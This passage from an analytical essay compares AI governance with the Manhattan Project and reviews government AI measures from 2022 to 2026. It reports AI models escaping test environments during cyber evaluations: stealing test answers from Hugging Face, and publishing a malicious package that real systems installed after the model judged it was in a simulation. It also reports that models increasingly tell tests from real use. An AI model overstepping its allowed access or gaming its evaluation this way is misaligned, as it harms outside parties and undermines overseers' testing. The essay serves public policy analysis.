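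So, unlike in 1942, the state would not be needed to provide the money. Its main contribution would be to put everyone's chips under one organisation, which Berg and Ho estimate would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. The companies would lose chips that they now use for customers and their own research. Berg and Ho add that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that very large training runs need preparatory experiments that take time regardless of funding.

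### Does AI resemble the bomb?

Martin and Halina think that people who invoke the Manhattan Project borrow the authority of a famous success without showing that their own plans deserve it. They argue that the project depended on five unusual conditions:

- physicists had already worked out most of the science;
- the technical problem was clear, and so was the test of success;
- many of the best experts had fled to the United States, and the war allowed the government to enlist them;
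- one project received an extraordinary amount of money;
- the scientists were terrified of a Nazi bomb.

Some of these differences have shrunk since 2019. AI now attracts far more money than the bomb did, and rivalry with China creates some of the same fear. The CSIS proposal contradicts the first point, arguing that AI developers already have the mathematics and basic designs and mostly need to refine them. Martin and Halina also understate the risk of the 1942 project, since Groves told DuPont to start on the plutonium works the day before the first chain reaction.

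The point about a clear problem still holds for safety. The Trinity explosion showed everyone involved that the bomb worked, but nobody has an equally decisive test of whether an AI much smarter than its makers will stay under control. The objection is therefore stronger against Hammond's proposal to make AI safe than against a race to build it, because a government could spend heavily on safety without being able to tell whether it had succeeded.

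Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal in private hands until governments regulated it. Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, suggests the Human Genome Project instead. These comparisons draw more attention to ordinary regulation and public benefit, but they fit badly if AI could cause a sudden catastrophe. They also rely for their appeal on the fact that the grid and the genome project succeeded.

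The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that talk of an arms race makes any restraint on AI companies look unpatriotic, like blocking the Manhattan Project. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) defends the comparison with the Manhattan Project, but only as an explanation of the builders' motives. Tallarita finds that the atomic scientists gave much the same reasons for continuing as AI developers do now, and concludes that people will very probably build superintelligence if it is feasible. This use of the precedent gives no reassurance that AI can be controlled.

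### Could a race defeat its own purpose?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* that the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner lasting military supremacy, is also a reason not to race, because it gives rivals strong reason to fear an American project. They call this the "Manhattan Trap". In their longer paper of that name, they say a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, and a concentration of power that harms liberal democracy.

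They argue that the two countries are in a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back if the other does too, rather than a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to the United States, racing alone 3, a race between both countries 1, and holding back while China races 0. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is better when *p* is above one half. In this example, inspections that raised American confidence in China's restraint from 40% to 60% would change the best policy from racing to restraint.

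The result depends on racing alone being worth less than mutual restraint. Someone who thinks a lone winner could control superintelligence might value racing alone at 5 instead of 3, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Aschenbrenner, who wants a clear American lead partly to buy time for safety work, is closer to that view. Much of the disagreement about the trap therefore concerns how likely the winner is to lose control of its own AI.

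In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a rival could act before an American project succeeded. It could spy on the project, disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, attack its data centres. They propose that states accept this mutual threat of sabotage as a deterrent against any bid for dominance. The Allied attacks on the Norwegian heavy-water plant are a wartime precedent for such sabotage.

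The threat is less reliable than it must be for the argument to hold. A government might not know how close its rival was, and sabotage could start a war while only delaying the rival's project. An American project could also spread its chips over many sites. But a single cluster drawing 7.4 gigawatts, of the kind Berg and Ho considered, would be hard to hide and an obvious target, whereas Los Alamos was beyond its enemies' reach. The objection undermines the hope that a country could run a race in peace, though it does not prove that the race would fail.

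### Private money and private command

The historian Adam Tooze rejects the comparison with the Manhattan Project because AI is privately financed. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026), he complains that people choose historical analogies with reassuring endings and so miss what is new. The atomic bomb came from a state programme, while AI, he wrote in a *Financial Times* column, emerged from the private business of search engines and advertising and now depends on Wall Street. He cites a colleague's observation that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas stopping the AI boom might.

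One reply is that private profit also mattered in the nuclear age. Tooze himself says that military contractors worked hard to keep Washington alarmed and spending. But those contractors had one main customer, the government, which could cancel its orders. AI companies, like the carmakers of 1941, have many customers and investors, so a government that wanted them to stop would have to impose losses on a large part of the market.

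Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares an American president, who can launch nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, with the head of an AI company, who can decide almost alone to release a powerful model. Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning about putting so much responsibility on one person. It does not hold for how the harm occurs, because a released model causes harm later, through the many people who misuse it. Gibbons also thinks analysts have neglected the differences in safety and the effect of treating AI as a "Manhattan Project" at all, and wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats.

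Aschenbrenner argues for state control because he thinks a single CEO should not command superintelligence and American institutions have a long record of keeping military power in check. But a project under the president could give the president the same control over superintelligence as over nuclear weapons. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with that nuclear arrangement. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders.

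The precedent partly supports the claim that a government could build AI faster, mostly by pooling chips and speeding up power supplies. It supports the claim of better control only in the limited sense that a government that owned the leading AI project would have the legal power to stop it, which it may lack over private firms. But the American government owned the atomic project and still continued it after Germany surrendered. Its ownership also did not restrain the Soviet Union. A Manhattan Project meant to make AI safe would need features the original lacked, including a way to decide when to stop and an agreement that rivals could check.

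## November 2022 to December 2026: what governments have done about AI

Governments have been reacting to modern AI for four years, which gives direct evidence of how fast they move. In 2026 the American government responded to new frontier models within weeks, and once within three days. Most of what it asked of their developers was voluntary, and its one binding restriction on a model lasted 18 days.

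### From ChatGPT to the repeal of Biden's order

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Eleven months later, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the compute of GPT-4, and share the results of their safety tests. The order did not give officials the power to block a model's training or release.

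Two days later Britain opened the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration had 28 signatories and concentrated on safety, according to MeriTalk, but it created no legal duties. The declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi instead stressed voluntary, industry-led measures.

President Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Congress had passed no law that would have outlasted the change of president. New York and California have a series of laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California's law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against such state rules. The order lets the attorney general sue, or withhold funds from, states that depart from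 a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025).

The European Union passed a general law on AI, the AI Act. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for these models began a year later. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Commission had no power to impose them until August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as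 hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and later still for some products. The proposal left the duties of frontier developers largely unchanged.

### April 2026: a model too good at hacking to release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that attackers could exploit, in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

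Mythos was a warning shot that hurt nobody. The first restraint came from the company, which gave up sales of its best model.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*. The law firm Jones Walker reports that the administration blocked an expansion of Anthropic's partner programme on 30 April. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites reports that an early draft of an executive order would have made government vetting compulsory.

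### The order that Trump cancelled, and the one he signed

By May the draft had become voluntary. Under it, a developer could offer the government up to 90 days of access to a powerful model before wider release, so that officials and trusted companies could look for dangers and repair vulnerable software. The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

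David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had telephoned the president that morning. He reportedly said that people in the industry feared a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement, slow American companies and give China the lead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), though neither company commented. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Those on the other side included Bessent and, from outside the government, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies on the populist right, who had asked for compulsory tests.

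Trump signed a shorter version in private on 2 June. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, works in the following way:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
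3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.
4. The partners use their early access to protect important systems such as power grids and banks.

The order also told federal agencies to strengthen their computer systems and set up a clearinghouse, under the Treasury, for finding and repairing software flaws. It expressly rules out any compulsory licence, and a company that ignores the review faces no penalty. The order threatens only people who use AI to break into computers, whom the attorney general must prioritize for prosecution under existing law. Tech Policy Press found it striking that the May draft made users criminally liable but left compliance voluntary for the companies that build the models.

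Some in the industry had wanted the review cut to 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won only a delay, because Trump then signed practically the same document. CSIS reads the 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those sympathetic to the industry. It also doubts the order changed much in practice, because most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release.

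The administration made its largest concession before 21 May, by giving up licensing and compulsory vetting. The cut from 90 days to 30 mattered less, because both versions were voluntary and a company that found 90 days too long could have offered fewer. The order may also allow longer delays than its reputation suggests. Just Security points out that the 30 days run only until the model reaches trusted partners, and that the order doesn't limit how long those partners may have it before everyone else.

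### Two models held back in June

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, his administration forced a model off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with stronger safeguards, on 9 June. On 12 June it received a directive under the export control laws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

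Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

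This is the clearest American example of restraint applied to AI. Officials acted three days after the release, compared with the 26 days between Pearl Harbor and the ban on selling new cars. They could act that quickly because export laws already gave them the authority. But they had no agreed way to judge how serious the danger was, and they used a law about foreigners to deal with a fault that an American could also have exploited. Anthropic's account is self-interested, but the company named the models that could do the same thing, whereas the directive gave no details of the government's concern. Relations between the government and Anthropic were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

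On 26 May, 17 days before the directive, Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted that without a settled procedure, the White House would respond to the next AI-based cyber threat with whatever it could put together under pressure. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and public standards.

Next, in late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI began with about 20 companies that the government had approved, and made clear that this limit was stricter than it had expected. After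 the Commerce Department ran more tests, OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July. A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance, saying that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

That denial is hard to accept, because OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its best product for refusing to be as careful as the government wanted. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) quotes a Georgetown University analyst who calls the arrangement "soft compliance" because the programme is voluntary in name, but a company cannot refuse once the White House sees a security risk. Such pressure can work quickly, but it depends on the mood of a few officials and gives companies no written rule to challenge.

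The administration finished the detailed framework for its voluntary reviews by 3 August, roughly on schedule, and showed it to the companies at a closed meeting the next day. The framework did not apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A day earlier, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and 27 other organisations from both left and right had written to Trump asking him to release it. They argued that a secret process favours the largest companies and leaves Congress without a model for legislation.

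### The Accord and its deadlines

Over the summer several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four commitments:

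- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that prevent unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent outside auditor who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

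Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Vice President Vance likewise praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October. On 3 December it agreed the first deadlines with the six companies. Each must form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external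 auditor" (Reuters, December 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that board reviews also have January dates. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

The auditors are due, awkwardly, a month before the standards they might use to judge the controls. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, which reports to a committee of the company's board, whereas the Federal Reserve itself examined the banks in the 2009 stress tests. Still, dates and named duties make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word than it was under the accord in September.

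### Subpoenas, chips and codes

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has acted without a new agreement, using its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News ("FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents", October 2026). Axios reports that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives ("The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe", October 2026). The commission can go to court if a company refuses to answer, so its demands are binding, unlike the Accord. But its power covers only what a company does to its customers or tells them, so it would be poorly suited to limiting a dangerous model whose maker had described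 it honestly.

The year's strictest lasting measure was aimed at China. Chinese developers had been renting time on Nvidia's best chips in data centres abroad rather than importing them. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to Morrison Foerster's "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access..." (November 2026). The Business Times, in "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (November 2026), cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The rule may slow AI development in China, but it does not slow American developers, who face less competition as a result.

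In early December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and to confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Digg, December 2026, "NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports", summarises the story). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their reply on 5 December, "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography", said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause. It also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

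The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies ("In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less", December 2026). Her argument is strong when other people's models are about to find the same weakness. It is weaker if the two companies are well ahead, since a delay of even a few months would let others replace vulnerable systems.

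### Europe and China

Europe and China entered 2026 with binding rules, so neither needed a new law to respond to Mythos. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* describes the June order as materially less prescriptive than either system. From August the European Commission could demand information from the developer of a powerful model, test the model, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. But the AI Act applies mainly to models on the European market, so the Commission had little power over a model that Anthropic kept for selected partners. Washington made both the decision that cut off European users' access to Fable 5 in June and the decision to restore it.

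Since August 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The requirement resembles the licence that Trump's order rules out, but it mainly targets political content and applies to services inside China. Chinese companies also publish open-weight models that people elsewhere can download. Anthropic found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could also identify the flaws in the Amazon report, so an American ban on Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from foreigners.

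| Measure | Whom it binds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Developers of very large models, until January 2025 | Those in the Defense Production Act |
| Chinese rules on generative AI, August 2023 | Providers of public services in China | Warnings or suspension of the service |
| EU AI Act, duties from August 2025 | Developers on the European market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
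| California's law, September 2025 | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Trump's order, 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies, but no developer | None |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, for 18 days | Fines or prison |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Nobody formally | None stated |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Nobody, though six companies signed | None |
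| FTC demands, 2026 | The companies that received them | Court orders to comply |
| Chip rule, 19 November | Companies that supply or use the chips | Fines or prison |
| NSA's cryptography request | Nobody | None |

### How fast was it?

The time from warning depends on whose warning counts. Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists warned in the *Independent* in May 2014 that AI could be the last great event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. If that is too vague, the count could start with the scientists' May 2023 statement on extinction risk. The trigger is also debatable. It could be ChatGPT, which made the pace of progress obvious, or Mythos, which showed a specific danger.

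| Starting point | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' warning, May 2014 | Biden's order | 9½ years |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Biden's order | 5 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Biden's order | 11 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | 32 months |
| Mythos, 7 April 2026 | Trump's voluntary order | 56 days |
| Mythos, 7 April 2026 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 66 days |
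| Mythos, 7 April 2026 | White House Accord | 175 days |
| Mythos, 7 April 2026 | Deadline for hiring auditors | 268 days |

The 2014 date is the better match for the other cases, because the ozone count starts with Molina and Rowland's theory and not with the scientific consensus that followed. On that measure AI took about four years less than the Montreal Protocol, but Biden's order asked for reports and the Protocol required cuts. The time from trigger was 66 days if a binding order that lasted less than three weeks counts as the first large action. If the action has to last, the federal government had still not taken one for American developers by early December, eight months after Mythos. (The chip rule is both binding and lasting, but its purpose is to hold back a rival.)

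In 2023, Matthew Barnett forecast that the United States would adopt AI safety rules before 2035. Eight years remain, but events already support his claim that society would not ignore the arrival of dangerous AI. An administration that had repealed its predecessor's rules was considering licences within weeks of Mythos, a model that had harmed nobody. The June directive also fits his worry about hasty and badly designed regulation.

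Yudkowsky and Soares were more accurate about what the attention would achieve. They expected ambiguous warning signs, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the flaw in Fable 5 was serious. They also doubted that governments would stop the development of superintelligence. The measures of 2026 delayed the release of a few models by weeks, and none of them limited what an American company could train. *People will try to make ASI* was right that competition with other countries would become a reason to hurry, since Trump cited the lead over China as his reason for dropping even a voluntary review. So far, the hopeful argument has been right about how soon officials would react but wrong about how much they would be willing to restrict.

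## Late 2026: is the danger from AI clear enough to force action?

An event or finding made each earlier danger clear to officials. The attack on Pearl Harbor ended the argument over whether the United States should fight, and the failure of Lehman Brothers convinced Congress, on its second vote, that the financial system might collapse. Measurements over Antarctica revealed the ozone hole in 1985, but governments agreed to end CFC production only after scientists had traced the loss to chlorine. Roosevelt backed the atomic bomb based on calculations, though most of Europe was at war when he read them.

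By December 2026, officials had strong evidence that AI posed a danger, because models had done harm nobody had asked for. They had weaker evidence about the source of the danger and very little about its size.

### Models that broke out of their tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model in an environment with almost no outside connection. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the environment, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and stole them. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and thought the models had gone to extremes to reach a very narrow goal.

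Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth among runs that this review had missed. In the tests, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The model had reasoned early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

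Meta and Google also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN ("An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing", August 2026) and The Indian Express ("Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI", September 2026). A faulty connection cannot explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a British government test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

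On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything was simulated. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence to make the surroundings look more real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

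The second account is more convincing, because it rests on experiments and is less flattering to the company. But it only partly explains the source of the danger, since Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause. The size of the danger is also uncertain. The models were running without the safeguards that ship with public versions, they stuck to their assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide their actions. In a simulation of a similar test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That could mean the problem is shrinking, though Anthropic is cautious about how well such simulations predict real-world behaviour.

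### A measurement of faster progress

AI's closest equivalent to the ozone measurements is an estimate published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

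METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the current acceleration. It tentatively estimates that help from AI itself accounts for about 80% of it, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Progress on messier work, which is harder to grade, may not have accelerated as much.

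Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help competitors. Anthropic controls who sees this data, whereas any country could send its own scientists to measure ozone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the data.

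Faster progress also does not necessarily mean present danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

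Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers:

1. Models improve through better software and through more computing power. If only the software side has sped up, it must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps two to three times.
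2. Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three times takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. The easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, so the boost needed today may be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold boost. Cotra warns that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

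This estimate depends heavily on the second step. If computing power mattered twice as much as labour, progress would grow with the cube root of labour, and ten times the labour would speed up software progress by only about 2.2 times instead of 3.2. Each improvement in AI would then do less to bring about the next. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. METR also said that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

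Governments have a shared scientific assessment of these risks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which plays a similar role to the 1986 ozone assessment. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, although they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. They reported that experts disagreed about how likely such an escape was. They also found that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results less trustworthy. But the report came out in February, before Mythos, the break-ins and METR's estimate.

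### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Two days later Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Basu notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) that Trump put these fears in the same category as climate change and the Russia investigation. David Sacks had already been blaming a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

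Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. DuPont is a partial example, since it supported international limits on CFCs that would also bind its foreign competitors. Altman likewise asked for the government's help with international coordination. A company can sincerely believe a warning that also serves its interests, but those interests give officials who distrust the company an excuse to ignore it.

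Trump's posts were a poor guide to his actions. His administration had already forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in June, and he signed the White House Accord 15 days after the "hoax" posts. In November he told CBS that the risks were manageable and "I don't mind guardrails", but that he did not want regulation to leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, 2026, "Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails"). He wrongly said that China had no such restrictions. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, "Trump warns against robust regulations..."). He had moved from denying the danger to calling it manageable, a position that requires him to impose few restrictions.

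The public is more worried. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of it. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and a similar share wanted it to protect workers, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Respondents didn't have to give anything up to say this, and some of those who want AI to slow down are mainly afraid for their jobs. Few thought either party was better at handling AI, so it is unclear which politicians would gain by acting.

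### Will people explain the warnings away?

Yudkowsky and Soares gave a reason to expect this confusion in *Will there be warning shots?* They argue that a hostile superintelligence would leave nobody a second chance, so any useful warning has to come from a much weaker AI, whose failures can be explained in other ways. If a terrorist used AI to create a pathogen, companies might say that the real problem was the terrorist and that they must hurry to build better AI for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares add that damage need not grow in proportion to ability, and that an AI "a tenth of the way to superintelligence" doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They expect each escape attempt to be only slightly worse than the last, so that people are used to them by the time one succeeds.

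Mythos is evidence against part of this argument. Officials were discussing compulsory vetting within weeks of its announcement, although it had harmed nobody. The danger was unusually easy to grasp because Anthropic could point to thousands of software flaws, and banks and governments already feared hackers. An AI's demonstrated ability can therefore influence policy before a disaster, at least when it makes a familiar danger worse.

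The content of the response fits their argument better, because it dealt with software flaws and did not limit the development of more capable models. OpenAI similarly concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that defenders also need access to powerful models.

Yudkowsky and Soares were less accurate in imagining that the developers would do the explaining away, though Anthropic's first account in July came close to that. Amodei later cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason to slow down, and warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The loudest dismissals came from the president, his allies and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. The developers' alarm has not yet slowed them much, since METR was measuring the acceleration at Anthropic in the same weeks that Amodei made his appeal.

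Some people think politicians will act without a disaster once they realise AI could kill them too, just as they take a possible war seriously before it starts. People who hold this view cite the atomic bomb, which frightened governments before anyone had tested one. However, Roosevelt responded to his fear of a German bomb by building an American one.

### Danger from AI, or from a rival's AI

A government that fears AI itself has a reason to restrain every developer, including its own, while one that fears a rival's AI has a reason to speed up its own developers and restrain only the rival. The same evidence can support either policy. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China. If METR is right about the pace and that pace holds across the American industry, six months now brings as much progress as a year did before. Someone worried about China would see a lead worth protecting,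 whereas someone worried about losing control of AI would see half as much time to make each advance safe.

Trump sees China's AI effort, rather than AI itself, as the clear threat, and considers it large enough to justify export controls and a refusal to regulate. Voters rank the two dangers differently. Slightly fewer than half of those polled considered competition with China highly important.

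Some measures address both fears, such as protecting models from theft or repairing software that any country's AI could attack. The administration has found these measures the easiest to act on. By late 2026 the danger was therefore clear enough to bring quick action on security, but there was no agreement that AI itself posed a danger that could force a government to restrain its own companies.

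### How much time the forecasts leave

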